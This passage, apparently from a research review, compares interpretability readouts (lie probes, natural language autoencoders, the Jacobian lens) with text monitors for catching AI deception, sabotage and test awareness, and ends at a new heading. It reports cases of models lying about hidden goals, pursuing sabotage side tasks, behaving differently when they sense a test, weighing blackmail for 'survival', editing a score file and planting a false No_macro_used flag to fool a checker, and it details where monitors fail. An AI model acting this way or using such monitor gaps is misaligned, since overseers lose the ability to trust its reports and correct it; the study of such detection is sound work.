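A developer can give the readout to the text monitor, as a number or a description, and let the monitor weigh it instead of combining two scores in a formula. The monitor may then ignore the readout or rely on it too much. Auditing agents with useful tools have the same problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a test by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which a monitor given the scores from deception probes improved only weakly, and did worse on one dataset.

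The right weight for a probe's flag depends on how many of its catches the text monitor shares. In the opening example, the probe flags 65 bad transcripts and 99 good ones, so 40% of its alarms are real. That share is lower among transcripts the text monitor cleared, assuming again that the two detectors have no false alarms in common. If they share 60 catches, 5 of the probe's 104 remaining alarms are real, or 5%. If they share 45, the figure is 20 of 119, or 17%. A monitor that uses only the 40% figure will give the flag too much weight in both cases. A single transcript isn't enough to determine the right weight, but a regression can estimate it from labeled cases.

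An experimenter can test how a monitor uses a readout by running it on each transcript three times: without the readout, with the real readout, and with a readout from another transcript. If the verdicts hardly differ, the monitor isn't using the readout. If the wrong readout often turns correct verdicts into mistakes, the monitor relies on it too much. The experimenter should also fit a regression that predicts the correct verdict from the monitor's text-only score and the readout. If adding the readout improves the regression's predictions but not the monitor's verdicts, the readout contains useful information that the monitor isn't using.

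### A protocol to register in advance

An experimenter with this many choices can nearly always find one that favors the readout. Writing down the choices before collecting the test results removes most of that freedom.

1. State the claim in one sentence, for example: "Adding this probe's score to this text monitor raises recall on sabotage when both methods raise false alarms on 1% of good tasks." Name one readout and one measure as primary, and call everything else exploratory.
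2. Freeze the text monitor, its prompt, the readout and the rule that combines them. The baseline should already be the strongest available combination of methods that don't use internals.
3. Divide the scenarios into three groups: one to fit the combination, one to set the thresholds and one to test. No scenario may appear in two groups.
4. Give the text monitor alone the same budget of false alarms as the combination, and set both thresholds on the second group.
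5. Fix the minimum number of good and bad cases, and the treatment of refusals, crashes and tied scores.
6. Choose the smallest gain worth having, based on what the readout costs to run and what a missed case costs. The example below uses 5 percentage points.
7. Run the test once. Report how many bad cases both methods caught, how many each caught alone, and how many both missed. Do the same for false alarms, and give the rates that each method actually reached.
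8. Compute the difference in recall with an interval resampled by scenario. If the false-positive rates on the test set differ noticeably, report that the comparison is no longer at equal cost.

The experimenter then uses the interval to decide whether the readout helps. If the whole interval is below 5 points, the readout gives no useful gain, even if the gain is statistically significant. If the interval is entirely above zero and reaches 5 points or more, the readout adds something. Any other interval is inconclusive, as is any test with too few cases. A non-significant result alone is never enough to conclude that there is no gain, because every readout would then appear useless in a small enough test.

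Suppose the bad cases in the opening example are independent. With 45 shared catches, the estimated gain is 12 points, with an interval of about 3 to 21, so the probe adds something, though perhaps less than 5 points. With 60 shared catches, the estimate is −3 and the interval is −10 to 4 at its widest, which counts as no useful gain. The same percentages from only 25 bad cases would give an interval of about −17 to 11, which would be inconclusive. Gao had to apply a similar rule to the AgentDojo test, which produced 38 bad cases, two short of the required 40. Gao labeled the support insufficient and did not run more cases to reach the minimum.

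## Detecting lies and sabotage: probes against text monitors

Several recent lie probes build on one that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They had a language model process simple statements of fact under two system prompts. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one, but the statements were the same. The probe learned to tell from the activations which prompt the model had received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probe skipped the last five tokens of each statement. It might cover "The blue whale is the" but not the word that made the statement true or false, so it had to rely on the effect of the instruction.

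The team tested the probe on scenarios that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations, and measured AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. The team cautioned that the deception in these tests was visible in the text. A capable text monitor might also have caught it, so the scores don't show that activations add anything to the log.

The headline recall figure later turned out to be too high. The team had set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would trigger it, and reported that the probe then caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on the threshold.

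### Probes that fail on other kinds of lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on a wider range of lies, including lies ordered by the system prompt, lies told to users who announce harmful intentions, and lies produced by fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues, who later got low scores on models they had trained to lie, report that this type of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities both performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

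Natarajan and colleagues asked whether better training prompts would improve the probes. They wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, some aimed at particular types of deception such as bluffing or concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of replies from Gemma 2 9B. The original pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing a pair separately for each test set raised the average to 0.797.

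The last figure is optimistic, because the team picked each prompt after seeing its results on that test set. They report that experiments on synthetic data support matching probes to types of lies in advance, but an evaluator must then know what type of lie to expect. The choice of probe made a large difference on one set of questions from the honesty benchmark MASK. The original probe scored 0.374, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies, while a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On another set, in which the system prompt could order the model to lie, the original probe already scored 0.984.

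When the team trained a probe on part of each test set and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained information that separated honest from deceptive replies, but what a probe learned was difficult to transfer to a new kind of lie. The near-perfect scores may also exaggerate how well the models represent lying, since a probe trained on one set can use any other consistent difference between its honest and deceptive cases.

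Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found the same problem in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which included a text baseline. They trained small neural networks on instructed lies from four models in Liars' Bench, first using the text alone and then adding output probabilities and activations. With 3,000 training transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.90 without activations and 0.98 with one layer of them. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the average was only 0.67, even with all the layers they used.

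Networks with more access sometimes transferred worse to unfamiliar settings. In one such setting, models chose wrong multiple-choice answers after users stated a harmful purpose. The networks with the most access and data had AUROCs of 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. AUROC was highest for networks that had output probabilities but no activations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that activations contain more detail specific to the training lies, and that networks can overfit to this detail.

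The gain from 0.90 to 0.98 on familiar lies is weak evidence for added signal, because the text baseline was limited. It received a compressed count of the tokens in the question and reply, without their order. Its input did not include the system prompt, which told the model to lie in the deceptive cases. The activations may have carried traces of that instruction, as the paper acknowledges. A language model given the full log could have read that instruction directly.

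Another response is to design the training data so that a probe has fewer shortcuts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) proposes a probe trained on elementary facts, such as city locations and chemical symbols, with answers that conflict with the model's instructions. Hollinsworth's team instead made the training data much larger and more varied.

### More data and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters are existing conversations to which the team added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" A "Yes" is false after a lie and true after an honest answer, so one conversation can supply several examples. Another 18% come mostly from models that lied in games, under pressure or while playing a disreputable character. The rest cover special cases such as misreported tool results. Half the transcripts contain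 a falsehood. Few include written reasoning, and most are much simpler than the work of a deployed agent.

The team trained four kinds of probe on this data:

- LinearEnsemble applies a separate linear classifier to each of six layers at a single token and averages the results.
- MLPEnsemble does the same with a small neural network for each layer.
- EFC, short for early-fusion covariance, combines the six layers at every token of the last exchange. It then uses the average of these combined activations and the way their components vary together across tokens.
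- The axial probe is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. It passes information between tokens and then between layers. For the largest Qwen model it has about 7.3 million parameters, compared with fewer than 25,000 for LinearEnsemble.

On held-out transcripts from the same sources, the axial and EFC probes reached AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.997. The single-layer classifiers averaged 0.925 for LinearEnsemble and 0.956 for MLPEnsemble.

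The team then tested the probes on agents committing sabotage, which the training data hardly covered. More data still helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from 39,000 training transcripts to the full set raised AUROC by 0.01 or less in ten of twelve combinations of probe and agent. With 39,000 transcripts, probes trained on 14 sources did about as well as probes trained on all 28, so variety mattered less than the failures of earlier probes might suggest.

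### Sabotage by AI agents

In the sabotage tests, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, an agent gets tools and an ordinary task. In some runs, the system prompt also includes an instruction to pursue a side task that the user did not request. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, with 700 planned runs per agent, and 628 BashArena tasks, with about 3,140 runs per agent.

After each step, the experimenters appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and applied the probes. The text monitors read the user's task and the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results up to that step, then gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A separate language model marked the first step that pursued the side task. That step and all later ones counted as bad, while earlier steps and all steps from ordinary runs counted as good.

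The strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The differences look much larger at a 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, on the largest Qwen agent, Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more bad steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

Both results can be true because recall at false-positive rates below 1% barely affects AUROC. A 28-point lead in recall at all of those rates would raise AUROC by only 0.0028. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5, the monitor behind the BashArena score of 0.976, had an AUROC only 0.004 below the probe's on the same steps from the Qwen agent. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 35% of the bad steps and the probe caught 73%.

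Even if the probe caught every bad step that Haiku caught, the steps that only the probe caught must make up 38% of all bad steps. An evaluator who used both monitors would catch those steps too, with a combined false-positive rate of at most 2%.

The probes did not lead everywhere. This is the percentage of bad steps that each detector caught on SHADE-Arena:

| Agent and probe | Allowed false-positive rate | Probe | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
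|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, EFC | 1% | 73.0 | none | none |
| | 2% | 83.3 | 60.3 | none |
| | 5% | 93.6 | 77.0 | 72.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra, LinearEnsemble | 1% | 45.6 | none | none |
| | 2% | 63.7 | none | 17.3 |
| | 5% | 78.9 | 84.8 | 88.9 |
| Kimi K3, EFC | 1% | 64.5 | 65.1 | none |
| | 2% | 75.5 | 75.1 | none |
| | 5% | 89.2 | 92.0 | 85.0 |

For each agent, the table uses the probe with the highest recall at the 1% setting. On Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as that probe. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, both commercial monitors caught more than the probe at the 5% setting.

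"None" means that the monitor could not raise any alarms without exceeding the allowed false-alarm rate, often because it gave too many good steps its highest score. Sol narrowly exceeded the 1% limit on the Qwen agent. At its strictest threshold, it falsely flagged 1.1% of good steps and caught 60.3% of bad ones, 12.7 percentage points fewer than the probe caught at 1%. An evaluator might be able to break ties between top scores by running the monitor several times on each step and averaging the results.

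The best probe design also varied by agent. On Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe caught 73.0% of bad steps at the 1% setting, the axial probe 50.3% and MLPEnsemble 21.8%. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simple LinearEnsemble probe beat the other three. An operator would have to choose a design before seeing such results. Probes also did badly on small models. On Qwen3.5-2B, the best one caught only 14% of bad steps at the same setting.

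### What the text monitors lacked

Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the agents' chain of thought because they expect it to become less useful for monitoring. A developer who keeps readable reasoning therefore can't assume that the probes would outperform a monitor that reads it. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested a closer case, predicting from a model's reasoning whether its answer would be safe. According to Hollinsworth's team, probes did at least as well as text monitors from the chain of thought alone. However, a monitor might recognize sabotage more easily than it predicts unsafe answers if the agent writes down its plan.

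The monitors also lacked the system prompt that assigned the side task. An agent computes its activations from its whole context, so a probe may detect traces of that instruction. This can't explain the whole result. On the Qwen agent, 11,021 of the good steps came from ordinary runs and 5,875 from runs with a side task that had not yet begun. A detector that knew only which runs had a side task would rank every bad step above the first group and tie with the second, for an AUROC of

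(11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875) / 16,896 ≈ 0.83.

The EFC probe must therefore have detected something about when the side task began. But the instruction may still have helped the probe, and an agent that developed a harmful goal by itself would have no such instruction in its context.

The log seems to contain most of the evidence in these tests, because the model that supplied the labels judged each step from its visible text and tool calls, using rules for recognizing the side task. A search of the BashArena runs found revealing phrases in 125 to 423 of the 628 runs for each side task with Qwen3.5-397B, but in only 8 to 24 with Kimi K3. Yet Haiku caught only 35% of Qwen's bad steps, compared with 48% of Kimi K3's, so many of its misses probably came from how it used or scored the text. The sabotage tests are therefore better evidence that a probe can use available information well than that the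 log lacks it.

The labeling rule may have favored the probes. It counts every step after the side task begins as bad, even if the step itself is harmless. The probes' question covers everything the agent has done so far, whereas a monitor that focused on the latest action would lose recall on these harmless steps.

Provider restrictions make some of the strongest monitors impossible to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no score on 3,434 of 21,720 steps from the Qwen agent because Anthropic's safety filter blocked the requests. The filter blocked about half of the bad steps and 5% of the good ones. The monitor's AUROC is no better than chance if a block counts as no alarm, and the blocks alone exceed a 1% or 2% false-alarm limit if each counts as maximum suspicion. Neither result measures how well Opus can recognize sabotage. OpenAI blocked only 16 of the same 21,720 steps for GPT-6.1 Sol, so its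 SHADE-Arena results in the table mostly reflect its own judgments.

All the agent results at fixed false-positive rates use thresholds that the team set on the test steps. In the hint test, where an answer key pushes a model away from its earlier answer, the team also tried thresholds set in advance, each chosen to flag 5% of honest transcripts held out from the training collection. On most models, the axial probe caught between 53% and 97% of the lies and falsely flagged at most 7% of honest answers. On Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the axial and EFC probes falsely flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers. A threshold that works on one model may not work on another, and the evaluator needs honest cases from the new model to check whether it does.

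### The same denial from two models

The clearest evidence that a probe can add information beyond the transcript comes from the two models that give the same denial when only one is lying. In the opening figure of *Telling FIBS*, the axial probe has an AUROC of 0.995 on this test. The text gives 0.997, apparently for a related comparison within one model, between the Bird Labs model's false denials of its own goal and its honest denials of goals it doesn't have.

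Each comparison controls for a weakness in the other. When two models give the same denial, their weights still differ, so a probe might detect some unrelated effect of fine-tuning. Comparing one model's denials of several goals keeps the weights the same, but the probe might respond to the topic of each question. A third test makes both explanations less likely. The Bird Labs model doesn't steer free customers, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials of the goal to them, at a threshold that flagged 94% of its lies to enterprise customers.

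On the seven models from the UK AI Security Institute, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the institute's best probe. But in this comparison Hollinsworth and colleagues left the chain of thought in the context, and they had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so some of the signal may have come from text that a monitor could also read. Much of the improvement seems to come from reading several layers and tokens at once, since single-layer linear probes trained on the same large collection had medians between 0.74 and 0.86.

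### Asking the model whether it lied

When the evaluator already knows what to ask, a self-report score is an alternative to a probe that takes much less work. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.913 for the self-report score and 0.908 for the axial probe on the denials of all eight hidden-goal models, with the reasoning removed. The self-report score needs no training data, whereas the team trained a separate probe for each model on its large collection of transcripts.

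The similar medians hide large differences between models. With each detector's threshold set to flag no more than 2% of that model's honest answers, they caught these numbers of lies:

| Hidden behavior | Lies | Caught by the probe | Caught by the self-report score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting requests that could harm animals | 153 | 77 | 54 |
| Uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers | 306 | 129 | 21 |
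| Fabricating citations | 108 | 40 | 30 |
| Promoting itself over other assistants | 261 | 45 | 111 |
| Underperforming at math in English | 282 | 13 | 16 |
| Assuming that the user is female | 621 | 299 | 460 |
| Assuming that the user is male | 456 | 115 | 276 |
| Promoting Bird Labs | 255 | 240 | 226 |

On the model that praises Anthropic researchers, the probe caught at least 108 lies that the self-report score missed. On the model that assumes the user is female, the self-report score caught at least 161 lies that the probe missed. Neither is better overall, but an auditor could benefit from using both. The study scores them separately, so it doesn't show how many lies they would catch together at the same false-positive rate.

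Self-report worked less well for monitoring agents. In both SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probe caught more bad steps than self-report did on each of the three largest agents, at a 1% false-positive rate. In the hint test, the self-report score did about as well as the axial probe on most of the larger models, but the probe did better on Qwen3.5-2B and two of the three Nemotron models.

Asking a model to confess can also mislead an evaluator. When Casademunt and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one of the two censored models they studied, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

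## Reading what a model represents but does not write

Test awareness is a model's internal representation that it is being tested, whether or not it says so in writing. Evaluators care about it because a model that recognizes a test may behave better there than in real use. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning. The models misbehaved covertly more often when remarks about testing were deleted and less often when such remarks were inserted.

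Anyone who has the chain of thought can count a model's remarks about being tested. If the model recognizes a test and writes nothing about it, the logs contain no direct evidence. A reader can still guess that the model recognized the test, because some test scenarios look obviously artificial, and a readout adds signal only if it improves on that guess. The improvement is hard to measure because nobody knows for certain which runs involved unwritten test awareness. An evaluator therefore can't compute recall or AUROC, as they can for a model organism's lies.

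### Training a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An NLA's verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, and its reconstructor both start as copies of the target, the model under study. Training goes as follows:

1. The researchers run the target on a large body of text and save its activations at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. They scale each activation to the same length. The target itself never changes.
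2. A new verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. To give it a warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guesses. The team admits that its prompt to Claude "deliberately leads the witness".
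3. In the main phase, the verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an activation h in place of one token, and writes a description z.
4. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads z and outputs a vector R(z).
5. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to a small error ‖h − R(z)‖², while a penalty discourages its writing from drifting. The reconstructor learns at the same time to get closer to h. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat with new activations.

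The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation h̄, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could have developed a private code. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente's team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

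### Test awareness in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The audit covered seven alignment evaluations and nine capability tests. The team picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an NLA description for each token, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as test-aware if at least one description did. A second grader looked for test awareness that the model had put into words.

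By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus never wrote that it might be in a test. It wrote this in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail evaluation, where the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In a test of destructive actions during coding, Anthropic reports NLA-measured awareness in 16% of transcripts, though Opus never stated any suspicion. The NLA-measured figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations. Two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also counted as aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

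These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one aware description in 50 is enough to count a transcript as test-aware. If each description had an independent probability f of counting as aware, the share of test-aware transcripts would be 1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰. A share of 5% would then need only about one aware description in 1,000, and 26% would need about one in 170. Descriptions from the same transcript aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but they show how a small error rate could produce a sizable result. The low rate on claude.ai makes a general error unlikely, but it doesn't rule out errors that occur mainly on text that looks like a test.

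Such errors are plausible because the grader had to distinguish awareness of being tested from recognition of a type of task. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions they graded by hand. But it counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, and a model could represent the format of a coding problem without representing that anyone is evaluating it.

In the blackmail evaluation, Opus sometimes wrote that the scenario might be a test, so the log provides a rough label for test awareness. The NLA found less awareness than Opus had stated, partly because 50 tokens cover very little of a response that runs to thousands. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written remark did not mention a test. An NLA can therefore miss test awareness that the model is writing about at that moment, so a low reading is poor evidence that awareness is absent.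 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model expects a test.

An evaluator could also ask the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente's team gives two reasons to prefer the NLA. The question may lead the model to combine clues that it hadn't combined when it acted, and a deceptive model may not answer honestly. Both reasons are reasonable, but the team reports no measured comparison of the two methods. For detecting hidden goals, the self-report score did about as well as a good probe, so a readout of test awareness should have to beat self-report too.

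### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a readout that needs no trained verbalizer. It improves on the logit lens by estimating the average effect that the remaining layers would have on a middle-layer activation, which the logit lens ignores.

Let h be the activation at some layer and token t. A slight change in h also changes the final-layer activations at t and at every later token. A matrix called the Jacobian contains the rates of change. For a single prompt, this matrix mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever that prompt requires. The researchers therefore average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

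J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)], where t′ ≥ t.

They then multiply an activation by J and apply the model's usual final step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the matrix that the model uses to turn final activations into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, either now or later.

The lens shows only part of what a model represents. Each entry is a single token, so the lens can miss concepts that take several tokens to express. Readouts from about the first third of the layers are mostly noise. In the layers where the lens works, about 25 word directions are typically active at once, and they explain less than 10% of the variance in the activations. According to the paper, a sufficiently practiced misaligned behavior might not appear in the lens at all.

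The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the blackmail scenario. The model, acting as an email assistant, reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. "Leverage" appeared as the model processed the emails about the affair, and "survival" appeared when it reached the shutdown notice.

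The researchers tested whether the words about fakery affected the model's behavior by removing the directions for 28 related tokens from its activations. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the intervention. Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%) with the intervention and in none of 180 without it. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3% with the intervention.

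These results make the 180 runs without blackmail less reassuring. But an evaluator could have raised this doubt without the lens, since the model wrote in most runs that it was in a test. The new information came from the intervention. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so test awareness was not the only thing preventing blackmail. The 180 runs also came from only six prompts, so they are less informative than 180 independent cases.

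### Checking a reading that has no label

One indirect check is to change the input in a way that should change the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente's team had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. NLA-measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, but several of the differences were within the noise.

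This shows that the reading responds to how realistic the prompt is, but not that the target model does, because a verbalizer that merely summarized the prompt would also mention tests less often once the prompt stopped looking like a test. A separate Claude grader often judged the rewritten prompts to be more realistic, so the change was visible in the text as well. The same objection applies to the gap between evaluations and claude.ai conversations.

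Intervening on the activations avoids this objection because it leaves the prompt unchanged. The team computed the difference between the activations for a prompt saying the model was being tested and those for a matched control prompt. Adding this vector raised NLA-measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered that measure. Both effects appeared even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two question-and-answer benchmarks on which Opus stated no suspicion.

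A verbalizer that only summarized the prompt would have failed this check. But the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads, so the increase mainly shows that the NLA can detect this vector after it is added. The decrease is more informative because it suggests that the ordinary activations already contained something that the NLA read as test awareness. Still, subtracting the vector may itself add a signal that the situation is real.

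Other interventions test whether the model uses the representation. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the Jacobian lens, and replacing its direction with that of "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Such a result applies only to the task tested. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while Claude processed a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

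Researchers can do something similar with an NLA by editing its description. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when the team added a random vector. This is good evidence that the description captured something that affected the answer. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the team reports that the experiment does not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

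A third check is whether different methods agree. In another test, Opus had to use a tool for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. Circuit tracing supported this, since features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool ran. Agreement on a specific mechanism like this one is more convincing than agreement on a transcript's theme, which two summaries will often share.

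The methods agree less clearly on whether the omission was deceptive. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, and the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. In what appears to be the same scenario, the Jacobian lens listed "hiding" before the tool returned anything and "secret" just after. The Jacobian lens paper attributes "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool outputs as hidden from the user. "Secret" could have the same source, in which case neither word is evidence of a plan to deceive.

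### Predicting behavior on altered inputs

If a reading explains why a model did something, it should help predict what the model will do when the circumstances change. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test this with a system called CHIVE, which samples 30 responses to each prompt and flags unexpected behavior. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behavior recurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error in a function that generated random numbers, apparently because the parameter names were misleading. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

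A second test used the results of these experiments as labels. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behavior. Some predictors could also make five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, all of which had helped in earlier audits of model organisms. Predictors with these tools did no better than predictors with only the transcript. This result held for two target models and three families of predictors, and several attempts to make the predictors use the tools better did not change it.

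The tools could have improved predictions, because a transcript doesn't show what the model would do with a different prompt. Their descriptions usually included the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The NLA helped in the random-number case, where it described the model as generating an integer between a minimum and a maximum. Irrelevant or misleading tool outputs in other cases canceled out such successes.

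Most of the behaviors in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. A plan to fool a grader might have a clearer internal representation. An evaluator who can query the model can also run an edited prompt instead of predicting its effect, but running a prompt won't show whether the model silently represented that it was being tested. CHIVE is therefore better evidence against using these tools to explain behavior than against using them to detect an internal state.

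The two uses are hard to keep apart. Karvonen and colleagues consider the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They conclude that tool outputs are only "suggestive evidence" for such claims, and that researchers should test them by intervening where they can.

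### Fluent descriptions can be wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, The Decoder reports that about 64% of claims about general topics were accurate, but only 24% of specific quotations and numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, because they found that recurring claims were more often true. These findings concern claims that anyone can check against the transcript, and the accuracy of claims about the model's unwritten reasoning is unknown.

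Denamganaï's draft, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tests whether an NLA can distinguish a true description from a nearly identical false one. He took the NLA's description of an activation and changed one claim so that it asserted something absent from the conversation. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the test picked the version whose vector was closer to the real activation.

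Each conversation's description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against altered versions containing a single false claim, the original won only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the result is consistent with guessing. Rewording the descriptions made little difference, which suggests that a private code in the wording did not cause this result.

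The test favors the NLA in one respect, since a human overseer could not compare a description with the activation itself. It may be too harsh in another, because it treats the NLA's original description as true, and such descriptions often contain errors. It also uses only one NLA for one small model. All the altered claims can be checked against the conversation, but the result matters for claims that can't be. An overseer needs some other reason to trust those claims, and a good reconstruction score doesn't provide one.

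The reconstruction score (FVE) may depend little on whether an NLA's descriptions are true. In another experiment, researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and told Claude to write false statements for the warm start of one of them. That NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 after a normal warm start, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The false descriptions still usually quoted the last token correctly, and a few accurate details like this may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims are far more accurate than those of either Qwen NLA, so the problem may be less severe in larger models. But its FVE is lower, at 0.61, so an evaluator can't use FVE to decide which NLA to believe.

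### Readouts in pre-release audits

The clearest case in which a readout changed an investigation involves a language error in early versions of Opus 4.6. The model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka, but the word does not seem to have caused the Russian reply. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions named that language well before the reply began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

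The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language. The team guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left untranslated, then searched the training data and found such examples. This is stronger confirmation than agreement between two readouts, because the training data are independent of the activations. An engineer might have guessed this from the transcripts alone, but the NLA gave the team a specific reason to look for it.

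In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated auditor returned invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress in interpretability research. Its reply alone doesn't show whether it overlooked the results, deliberately concealed them or judged them to be fake. While the model processed the results, the Jacobian lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which supports the explanation that it judged them to be fake. The readout doesn't explain why the model invented other findings.

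In other cases, the readouts mostly add a motive for misconduct that is already in the log. When Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file instead. The Jacobian lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, but the edit was also visible in the log. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to "True". The code shows that this was false. The visible reasoning didn't mention a checker, but NLA descriptions described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

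It is unclear how much this description adds, because a text monitor might infer the same motive from the variable's name. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, don't include a comparison with a monitor that reads the transcript. An auditor could make this comparison by asking several text monitors what the variable was for before opening the NLA's descriptions. If most of them answered that it was meant to fool a checker, the NLA would corroborate a conclusion the log already supported.

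## Finding hidden goals in an audit

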